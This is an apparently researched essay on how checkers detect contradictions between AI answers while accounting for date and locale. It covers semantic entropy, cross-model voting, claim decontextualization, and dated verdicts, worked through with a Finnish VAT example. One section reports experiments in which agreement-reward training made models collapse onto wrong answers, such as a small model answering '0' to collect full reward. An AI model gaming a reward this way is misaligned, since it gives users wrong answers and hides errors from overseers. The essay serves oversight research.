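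| Question | Four answers | Semantic entropy | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Toronto, Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver | 1.04 | All are false (it is Ottawa) |
| Who is the pope? (28 May 2025) | Francis, Francis, Francis, Francis | 0 | All are stale |
| What is the minimum age for buying alcohol? | 21, 21, 18, 18 | 0.69 | Each is right for some country, but none names it |

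The method works well for Canada. For the pope, it gives the best possible score to an out-of-date answer, and for alcohol it gives a worse score to answers that could all be true. It can also make errors when some dates are less precise than others. Farquhar and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged the launch of a television service because some answers said "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups because the full date implies the year but not the reverse.

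"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" describes a method that samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree in meaning. It is designed to catch wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used to pick words. The paper says the method makes progress on part of the problem of scalable oversight but doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Stale answers are often systematic, because every sample comes from the same old training data. If the system searches the web, some samples may use newer pages, and the disagreement can reveal the error.

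*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on errors that each model repeated in all 16 of its answers to a question. Semantic entropy scored wrong answers higher than right ones 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were repeated, where guessing would give 50%. Low figures for repeated errors are almost guaranteed, since semantic entropy measures disagreement and these errors have none. A more worrying result is that larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones, or slightly more. The questions were about trivia and science, so applying these results to stale answers is an inference.

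Leaving information out of a question can also make a model look too certain. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) uses three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer, another has several, and the third lacks something needed to answer it, usually a clear subject. When a detail was missing, models almost never asked for it. They tended to choose one meaning and answer confidently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. When a question had several right answers, models instead looked uncertain because they varied their answers, even though any of them would have been acceptable.

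In other cases, answers disagree because the question doesn't specify a place. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of the most common rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite on the continents and mafic rock, such as basalt, under the oceans. They found that measures of uncertainty predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, and that adding information about which questions were ambiguous improved error prediction.

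Semantic entropy could not supply that information itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, it separated ambiguous questions from clear ones only slightly better than chance (0.50 to 0.56 on three datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes using a second model to judge whether the answers differ because the question is unclear or because the first model lacks knowledge. Clarifying the questions that the second model labelled unclear greatly reduced the uncertainty. This approach can help when answers about the drinking age differ, but not when all four answers are "Francis", because it relies on differences between answers.

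### Asking different models

A second model may have newer training data or a different default country, so it can expose errors that the first model always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the errors one Qwen model made every time were also ones a larger Llama model made every time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a much higher figure. When models got a multiple-choice question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The two figures have different denominators, since the 87% covers only models that had already failed, while the 9.6% is a share of all the first model's repeated errors, including errors on questions the second model could answer. Multiple choice also makes it easier to agree by accident. So a second model may catch many errors, but when both are wrong, they may well give the same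 wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models are particularly likely to share their mistakes.

Taking a vote among models doesn't solve this. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority answer was right for only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A vote could do especially badly after a recent change. If four models trained before April 2025 and one with web search had been asked on 28 May 2025 who the pope was, the vote would probably have gone to Francis by four to one.

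Two models can give different names when neither is wrong. If one says "In January 2025, the pope was Francis" and the other names Leo XIV, a checker that compares only the names will report a false contradiction. The same can happen when one system has the user's location and answers for Nigeria, while another doesn't have it and answers for the United States.

### Changing the language or the date

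*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay et al., 2025) tested whether 14 open models could name the country that a city, artist, festival or other subject belonged to, using about 800 facts in 13 languages. Several models placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed to do so in English. Llama 3 70B placed Dijon in France in English, but in Hindi it confused the name with Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil.

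The table compares error rates when the question was in the language of the country concerned, such as French for Dijon, with those in the other 12 languages. The last column shows the difference. If a model is wrong 2.4% of the time in the country's language and 9.9% of the time in another, then it must answer at least 7.5% of the questions correctly in the first language and wrongly in the second.

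| Model | Errors in the country's language | Errors in other languages | Pairs with only the first answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4% | 9.9% | At least 7.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.2% | 16.5% | At least 12.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0% | 45.8% | At least 35.8% |

These are real errors, because Dijon is in France whatever language the question is in. A checker can therefore compare the answers without knowing where the user lives. It can't do the same with "What is the minimum wage?", because the language can affect which country's rules a model uses, as Wang and Suresh found. If the question names the country, the language should no longer matter, and a difference between the answers is again evidence of an error.

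A model can be consistent across languages and still be inaccurate. Aggarwal and colleagues score how well a model's knowledge carries over between languages, and a model with equally high error rates on both sides of the comparison gets a perfect score. They therefore combine this score with a separate one for accuracy.

Comparing answers from different dates can favor the worse system. A system that named Starmer as British prime minister in June 2026 and Burnham in August was right both times, but a checker that ignored the dates would flag the answers as contradictory. It would pass a system that still named Starmer in August, although that answer was out of date.

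### How many flags could be spurious

Suppose a checker compares two answers to each of 1,000 questions. In their study, Zhang and Choi estimate that 16.5% of questions are context-dependent. All other figures in this example are assumed. The example also assumes that the checker flags every pair that looks incompatible and makes no other mistakes, and that no pair belongs in both groups.

| Step | Number |
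| --- | --- |
| Questions | 1,000 |
| Context-dependent questions (16.5%) | 165 |
| Pairs with different answers for different valid contexts (40% of 165, assumed) | 66 |
| Genuine contradictions (assumed) | 50 |
| Total flags | 116 |
| Spurious share of flags (66 ÷ 116) | About 57% |

An overseer who treated every flag as a genuine contradiction would put the rate at 11.6%, when it is really 5%.

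The 40% is the hardest number to justify, since it depends on how the checker collects the answers. If s is the share of context-dependent questions that receive answers for different valid contexts, the spurious share of the flags is

165s ÷ (165s + 50)

Changing only s gives these results:

| Share answered for different contexts | Spurious flags | Spurious share of all flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
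| 5% | About 8 | 14% |
| 10% | About 17 | 25% |
| 20% | 33 | 40% |
| 40% | 66 | 57% |
| 60% | 99 | 66% |

Half the flags are spurious when s is about 30%. Repeated samples from one model would probably give a low s, and comparisons across countries or years a high one. A low s doesn't mean that the check finds more errors, because a stale answer that a model repeats every time produces no flags, genuine or spurious. The spurious share of flags would rise as models improved, because they would make fewer genuine errors while facts such as the legal drinking age would still differ between countries.

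### What a model could learn from a penalty for disagreement

Developers can also reward agreement in training, which doesn't require a set of correct answers. In the simplest version, a model samples several answers and receives a reward for each one that matches the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training pushes the model towards always giving the answer it was most likely to give at the start, even if that answer is wrong.

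Experiments have produced extreme cases. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science problems with a reward for agreement among its samples. It eventually answered "0" to questions about a sugar solution and a spinning wheel, even though its working contained the right answers, and it received the full reward because its samples all agreed. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), an even smaller model trained for agreement on multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

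None of these experiments tested whether models learn to hide differences of date or place, so the likely effects described here are an inference. Suppose a model asked for the minimum age for buying alcohol answers "21" in 70% of samples and "18" in the rest. A reward for agreement would push it towards "21" for everyone, including people in London. If old text led the model to name a former office-holder more often than the current one, the reward would favour the former.

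A model could also learn to be vague. "It depends on where you live" is the same every time and is hard to contradict. "It is 21 in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom" would be just as consistent and much more useful, but the reward doesn't favor it. The longer answer might do worse, since the model could name different countries in different samples.

Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve another. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The share of pairs with badly inconsistent probabilities fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between forecasts for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They consider this only a small piece of evidence, and it came from changing the prompt rather than from training.

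A penalty would do less harm if it applied only to answers about the same date and country. The model could then answer one user "21 in the United States" and another "18 in the United Kingdom" without losing any reward. But training would still not discourage an outdated answer the model gave every time, unless it also used a source that showed the fact had changed.

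## How a checker can date and locate a claim

A checker can avoid many spurious contradictions by working out which time and place each answer is about before comparing it with another. Part of this work has to happen when the user asks the question, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the details later. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Record when and where the user asked the question, which model answered, its stated knowledge cutoff and any sources it used.
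2. Extract the claim from the answer.
3. Rewrite the claim so that it makes sense on its own.
4. Attach a reference time and a locale, marking each as stated, inferred or unknown.
5. Find evidence about that time and place.
6. Compare the claim with the other system's claim.
7. Return one of the four results: contradictory, compatible, stale or undecided.

### Two answers about value added tax

Each country in the European Union sets its own standard rate of value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales. Finland and Estonia have raised theirs recently.

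| Period | Finland | Estonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to August 2024 | 24% | 22% |
| September 2024 to June 2025 | 25.5% | 22% |
| From July 2025 | 25.5% | 24% |

The answer "24%" was right for Finland until the end of August 2024, wrong for both countries for the next ten months, and right for Estonia after that.

Suppose that on 10 October 2025 someone in Helsinki asks two AI systems, "What's the standard rate of VAT?" The rates above are real, but the systems and their answers are invented.

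| Record | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking time | 10 October 2025 | 10 October 2025 |
| User's location | Finland | Finland |
| Stated cutoff | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| Sources | None (it did not search) | A page from the Finnish tax office |
| Answer | "It's 24%." | "It's 25.5%. It went up last year." |

Both systems received the user's location with the question. The log should show this, because a system without the location might have answered for another country.

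System A's answer contains one claim, and system B's contains two, that the rate is 25.5% and that it rose last year. The word "standard" appears only in the question, but a checker has to add it to every claim. Finland taxes food at a lower rate, so without that word a correct answer about food would seem to conflict with system B's.

### Making a claim stand alone

A checker can't verify "It's 24%" without knowing what "it" refers to, or a claim about "last year" without knowing which year that was. Researchers call the task of rewriting such sentences decontextualization. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, define it as rewriting a sentence so that readers can understand it on its own, and so that it is true in the same circumstances as the original was in context.

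Choi and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia sentence about Croatia's football team: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final." The rewritten version names the team and the World Cup but keeps "thus far". Choi and colleagues assume that the time and place of writing or reading stay the same, so the rewrite doesn't need to include them.

This assumption is reasonable for showing a reader a sentence from an encyclopedia, but it leaves out the context a checker most needs when comparing answers from different dates or countries. Under their definition, "The standard rate of VAT is 24%" is already complete. A checker needs the sentence to include a date and a country, which would make it closer to one of Quine's "eternal" sentences.

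Adding too much context can also make a claim harder to check. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue that a claim should contain just enough detail to make its meaning clear. "Ann Jansson won a medal" may need "the Swedish footballer" to show which Ann Jansson it means. If the claim also gives her date of birth and her club, a checker has to confirm those too, and many articles about her won't mention them. Among the rewrites that make the meaning clear, Gunjal and Durrett prefer the one that the most documents would support.

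The same applies to tax. Someone could rewrite system B's claim as "The standard rate of VAT in Finland, which the government raised to reduce its deficit, is 25.5%". A tax office page that gives only the rate would not support the part about the deficit, so a checker might reject a correct answer.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method for extracting factual claims from text. In "They will update the policy next year", Claimify treats "they", "the policy" and "next year" as ambiguous. It resolves them only if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning from the question and the surrounding text. Otherwise, it labels the whole sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if part of the sentence is clear.

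Claimify usually puts context that it has inferred in square brackets. With the same notation, the three VAT claims become:

- System A: The standard rate of VAT [in Finland] is 24% [on 10 October 2025].
- System B: The standard rate of VAT [in Finland] is 25.5% [on 10 October 2025].
- System B: The standard rate of VAT [in Finland] rose to 25.5% in [2024].

The third claim shows why the log needs to include the time each question was asked. If a checker read "last year" in 2026 and had no record of when system B answered, the checker would date the increase to 2025.

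*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs a model to include the time and place "when present" and to use only the question and the surrounding text. This stops the model from inventing a date but leaves an undated answer undated, so the program that runs the check has to supply the time the question was asked and the user's location.

*DecMetrics* (2025) suggests that replacing "he" with a person's name in a claim may do little for a fact-checking system, because the system can often infer the name from the documents it retrieves. The rewrite may also introduce mistakes. This argument against rewriting claims is good for pronouns but weak for dates. If a checker retrieves one page with Finland's old rate and another with the new one, the pages cannot show which period the user was asking about.

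### Storing time and place separately

A checker should keep the time and place separate from the rest of the claim, so that it can check and correct each one. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, do this by storing a subject, a relation and a value, and attaching any extra conditions as separate qualifiers. System A's claim would look like this:

(Finland, has standard VAT rate, 24%), time: 10 October 2025

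When a model checks the claim, it also identifies which part is wrong. The core of the claim and each qualifier count equally towards the score, so this two-part claim would get half marks if only one part were wrong. That seems fair for a biography that gets one year wrong, but it is generous for a tax answer, since a shop that followed system A's advice would charge every customer the wrong amount.

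The separate marks are more useful than the score for finding out what went wrong. If 24% was Finland's rate at an earlier time, the answer is out of date. If it is another country's current rate, the system may have assumed the wrong country.

The checker should also record how it obtained each part of the scope.

| Claim | Reference time | Locale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: the rate is 24% | 10 October 2025, inferred from the present tense and the log | Finland, inferred from the user's location |
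| B: the rate is 25.5% | 10 October 2025, inferred from the present tense and the log | Finland, inferred from the user's location and the cited page |
| B: the rate rose to 25.5% | 2024, inferred from "last year" and the log | Finland, inferred from the user's location and the cited page |

Every entry here is inferred, which is probably common for short answers. System A would have stated its locale if it had written "In Finland, it's 24%". Recording the reason for each inference lets a reviewer reverse it. For example, if the user turns out to have been a tourist asking about prices at home, the reviewer can change the locale without redoing the rest.

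### How often the context is missing, excessive or wrong

Researchers have measured several kinds of mistake in rewritten claims.

| Study | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues | A model's rewrites with sufficient, correct context | 67.5% |
| Choi and colleagues | People's rewrites with sufficient, correct context | 78.5% |
| Gunjal and Durrett | Claims still ambiguous after rewriting (three methods) | 24% to 76% |
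| Gunjal and Durrett | Claims with unnecessary detail (three methods) | 0% to 56% |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Claims whose verdict changed with fuller context (four methods) | 11.5% to 13.5% |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Claims that did not follow from the original text (four methods) | 0.8% to 10.9% |

For the first two rows, two of the researchers judged 100 Wikipedia sentences that both people and the model had edited. Both sometimes made the same kinds of mistake, including leaving out a time that was in the article. In a pilot study, Choi and colleagues found news and literary texts harder to rewrite than encyclopedia articles, so the rates may be worse for other kinds of text.

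Gunjal and Durrett's percentages come from only 25 claims per method, so each claim accounts for four percentage points. Still, they show a clear trade-off between ambiguity and unnecessary detail. A cautious prompt from SAFE, an earlier method, never added unnecessary detail but left 76% of the claims ambiguous. A simpler prompt left 28% ambiguous and added too much detail to 56%. Gunjal and Durrett's own method left 24% ambiguous and added too much detail to 24%.

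In a larger test, Gunjal and Durrett wrote articles that supported a claim's main fact but left out one of the details that rewriting had added. They estimate that unnecessary detail could cause a checker to reject a supported claim in 1.7% to 9.6% of cases, depending on the prompt. They also reviewed the results by hand because the automatic test had flagged some necessary additions as potential problems. For example, one rewrite changed "All taxes must be paid by April 15" to "In the US, all taxes must be paid by April 15", and they considered the added location necessary.

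Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether missing context changes the verdict on a claim. They took claims that four methods had extracted from Microsoft Copilot's answers and wrote a second version of each with as much context as possible. They searched for evidence separately for the two versions and compared the verdicts. For about one claim in eight, one version was supported and the other was not. Of the four methods, Claimify had the lowest rate with Google, at 11.5%, but the others were within two percentage points. Some of these differences may be due to chance in the search results rather than missing context, because each version had its own search.

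In another 7% to 10% of cases, the evidence supported both versions, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. The checker may have accepted the shorter one after reading about a different person or event. A checker could make the same mistake with dates if it accepted "Finland's standard rate is 24%" based on a page from 2023.

None of these figures measures how often a rewrite gets the time or place wrong. According to Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, SAFE mainly resolves pronouns and phrases such as "the company", while Molecular Facts mainly distinguishes people or things with the same name. VeriScore, an earlier method, concentrates on time and place, but its overall scores combine these with every other kind of context. TriQua's main test also combines them, because it compares total scores for 157 biographies with human ones. A developer who needs accurate dates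 would have to test them separately, perhaps by removing or changing the dates in a set of answers and checking what the rewritten claims contain.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict (2026)* examines a less obvious risk, that the model extracting claims may replace what the text says with something it remembers from training. This happened mainly when the instructions allowed the model to correct the text. When the instructions were neutral or told the model to use only the passage, it affected 0.2% to 0.5% of claims. Dates seem more vulnerable, since in two of the tests 2% to 3% of claims containing a year still gave the original year. These were controlled tests, so the rates in working systems may differ.

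Such a correction is worse for a checker than an ordinary mistake because it hides the error the checker is looking for. If the extraction model replaced system A's "24%" with Finland's new rate, "25.5%", the two systems would appear to agree. The log should therefore keep the original wording next to each extracted claim.

### Finding evidence and comparing the claims

The checker now needs evidence about Finland on 10 October 2025. A tax office page from September 2024 shows when the new rate began, but not whether it still applied 13 months later. A page dated on or after 10 October 2025 would be better, as would an official record of every rate and when each one applied. The record would also show that 24% was the previous rate.

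Both claims are about the same country and day, and a country has only one standard rate at a time, so the claims conflict. The official rate was 25.5%, so system B was right and system A's answer was out of date. System A's stated cutoff of June 2024 could explain the error, because the new rate had not taken effect by then.

Small changes to the log would lead to a different result.

| Change | Result | Reason |
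| --- | --- | --- |
| System A's user was in Estonia | Compatible | 24% was the Estonian rate |
| System A's user was asking about a sale in Finland in August 2024 | Compatible | 24% was still the Finnish rate |
| The log has no location for system A's user | Undecided | 24% was right for Estonia but out of date for Finland |
| System A answered "26%" | Contradictory | Finland has never had a standard VAT rate of 26% |

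In the first case, system A's training data ended in June 2024, before Estonia had adopted its increase to 24%, so the system may have repeated the old Finnish rate and been right by luck. The two answers are compatible, but a checker that has recorded the cutoff can see that system A may be unreliable on other questions about Estonian tax.

### Why a verdict also needs a date

Evidence can change after a checker has used it. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built the VitaminC dataset from Wikipedia edits. In one edit from early 2020, the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany rose from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim that there had been more than 400 cases, and the new sentence supports it. Two checkers who read different versions could give opposite verdicts and both be right about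 the version they read.

Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact, while the rest changed only the wording or style. They then wrote claims whose verdicts depended on which version of the sentence was used as evidence. Together with artificial edits, this produced almost 489,000 pairs of claims and evidence.

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether a checker would change its verdict when they replaced a passage with a nearly identical one that supported the opposite conclusion. A small model trained on FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset, changed its verdict in 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. A checker that fails this test may keep its old verdict when given newer evidence.

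The test does not measure whether a checker can choose the right evidence for a given date. One of the paper's examples, about Toyota Prius sales, shows why that is a separate skill. The old sentence gives total sales as 4.7 million "through September 2014", and the new one gives 5.264 million "through July 2014". A running total can't be higher in July than in September of the same year, so at least one sentence must contain an error, but the dataset treats each sentence as the evidence for its own claims.

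In another example, the researchers asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write a claim based on the edit about Germany. GPT-3 began the claim with "As of 14 March", although the sentence contained no date. The checker trained on VitaminC still marked the claim as supported. This is a single case with models from several years ago, but it is a reason to check a date separately from the number next to it.

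Reference answers go out of date in the same way. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, selected the time-sensitive questions from five popular question sets. They used a search system to find the current answers and compared them with the reference answers as of 19 July 2025.

| Question set | Released | Outdated answers to time-sensitive questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% |
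| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% |

SelfAware, for example, still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. Across the five sets, GPT-4o mini would have been marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. The rates for the other seven models ranged from about 8% to 22%. These sets can therefore make a model with newer knowledge look less accurate than it is.

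The table covers only time-sensitive questions, so the share of outdated answers in each complete set is lower. The figures are also rough, because each mistake by the search system could make a good reference answer look outdated. People reviewed 105 of the system's answers and judged about 90% to be correct.

The figure for BoolQ is particularly hard to believe because BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and two sets of random answers would disagree only about half the time. Each question also comes with a passage, so an old answer may still be correct if the task is to answer from the passage. The models did tend to follow the passages. One model's answers matched the old reference answers more often than the current facts when it was given the passages, and matched the current facts more often when it wasn't.

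Recording a date with each verdict would prevent much of this confusion. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, point out that an undated verdict holds for the day the annotator searched. None of the 14 other benchmarks they compared with their Japanese one recorded a date for its verdicts, although six included some information about time. Each of the 1,913 claims in their own benchmark has a reference time, which the checker also receives. For example, the claim that Japan has announced no decision to abolish its ¥1.1 million gift tax exemption in 2024 has the verdict "supported" as of 15 February 2026.

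The answers to 46% of the benchmark's 85 questions can change over time, well above the 15% to 20% that Zhang and Choi estimated for Google searches. The share is higher partly because the questions come from misleading claims on social media, many of them about government policy or companies. Telling the checker the reference time changed the scores of some models but not others.

In the VAT example, the checker should store its verdict as "stale for Finland on 10 October 2025" with the date of the newest evidence. It should also save a copy of the page it used, since the tax office will replace the page if the rate changes again. Otherwise, someone who follows the link in 2028 may conclude that the checker made a mistake.

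### What to do when the scope is missing

Many logs lack some of these details. A checker then has four options, and each can produce a different result for system A's "24%" and system B's "25.5%". The table covers the case where neither answer states a time or place.

| Rule | Result for the two answers | Error it invites | Records it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the asking time and the user's location | Stale | Rejecting a correct answer about an earlier period or another country | Time of the question, user's location, whole conversation |
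| Assume the date of each system's evidence | Compatible | Excusing stale answers | Model version, cutoff, searches, dates of sources |
| Ask both systems again with the same date and place | Depends on the new answers | Judging a system on an answer that the user never received | Exact prompts, model versions, settings |
| Withhold judgment | Undecided | Missing real errors | The missing detail and the original answers |

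It is usually best to assume that a question in the present tense, such as the one about the pope, refers to the time it was asked, unless the conversation has established another time. If a bookkeeper is discussing a sale from August 2024 and asks "What's the rate?", the correct answer is 24%. A checker that sees only the last question would mark that answer as outdated.

A milder version of this rule tells the checker when a statement was made without assuming that the statement is about that date. *TSVer* (2025), a benchmark for checking claims against figures that change over time, puts "stated on" and a date in its prompts. The checker can then work out that "last year" in a claim made in 2025 means 2024, or that a claim about the 1990s isn't about the date it was made.

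Assuming that a claim refers to the evidence date has the opposite weakness, because it makes System A's "24%" a true claim about June 2024 even though the user in Helsinki still has the wrong rate. The model's stated cutoff may also be later than the date its answers reflect.

A checker could ask both systems again and state the date and place in the question, so that it is clear what each new answer refers to. An example is "What was the standard rate of VAT in Finland on 10 October 2025?" If the systems still disagree, the disagreement is probably genuine, though models do not always follow a date in the prompt.

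But the new answers can't show whether the old ones were right. System A might now give 25.5% because its developer has updated it, because the clearer question helped, or by chance. To tell which, the checker would need the same model version with the same settings, and would have to ask the original question several times as well. This may be impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model.

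Withholding judgment is the most cautious option. In the system described in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the program changes a model's verdict to "not enough information" if it fails any of several rules. For example, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the model has judged to point the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. For a claim about what someone said, a second check tests whether the passages establish who said it, what they said and when.

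This approach leaves many cases undecided. In Niwa and colleagues' benchmark, professional annotators labelled 29% of claims "not enough information", even though they had web pages to examine for almost every claim. A checker that excuses every undated answer also gives developers a reason to train systems that leave dates out.

A reasonable compromise is to withhold judgment only when the missing detail could change the result. This applies Metropolitansky and Larson's test for missing context to time and place. Suppose the log shows that the user was in either Finland or Estonia. The answer "24%" is right for one country and wrong for the other, so the checker should leave it undecided. The answer "26%" is wrong for both, so the checker can reject it. The possible places should come from evidence, in this case the log, as in the stricter test of MIND's results.

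### Keeping a log that allows the choice

A log that contains only the question and the final answer rules out most of these options. To keep all four open, it should include:

- the full conversation and the exact answer;
- the date and time of the question, with the time zone;
- the user's country or region, how the system obtained it, and whether the model received it;
- the model's version, settings, hidden instructions and stated cutoff;
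- whether the system searched, with copies and dates of the pages it used;
- each extracted claim, its scope, and whether each part of the scope is stated, inferred or unknown;
- the verdict, the evidence behind it and the latest date that the evidence covers.

The time zone can matter on the day a rule changes. At 10:30 p.m. in London on 31 August 2024, it was already 1 September in Helsinki, and Finland's new VAT rate had just taken effect.

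The location should be only as precise as the question requires, because a detailed record of users' movements puts their privacy at risk. For a question about VAT in Finland or Estonia, the country is enough. If the answer depends on the state or city and the system keeps only the country, the checker should mark the state or city as unknown.
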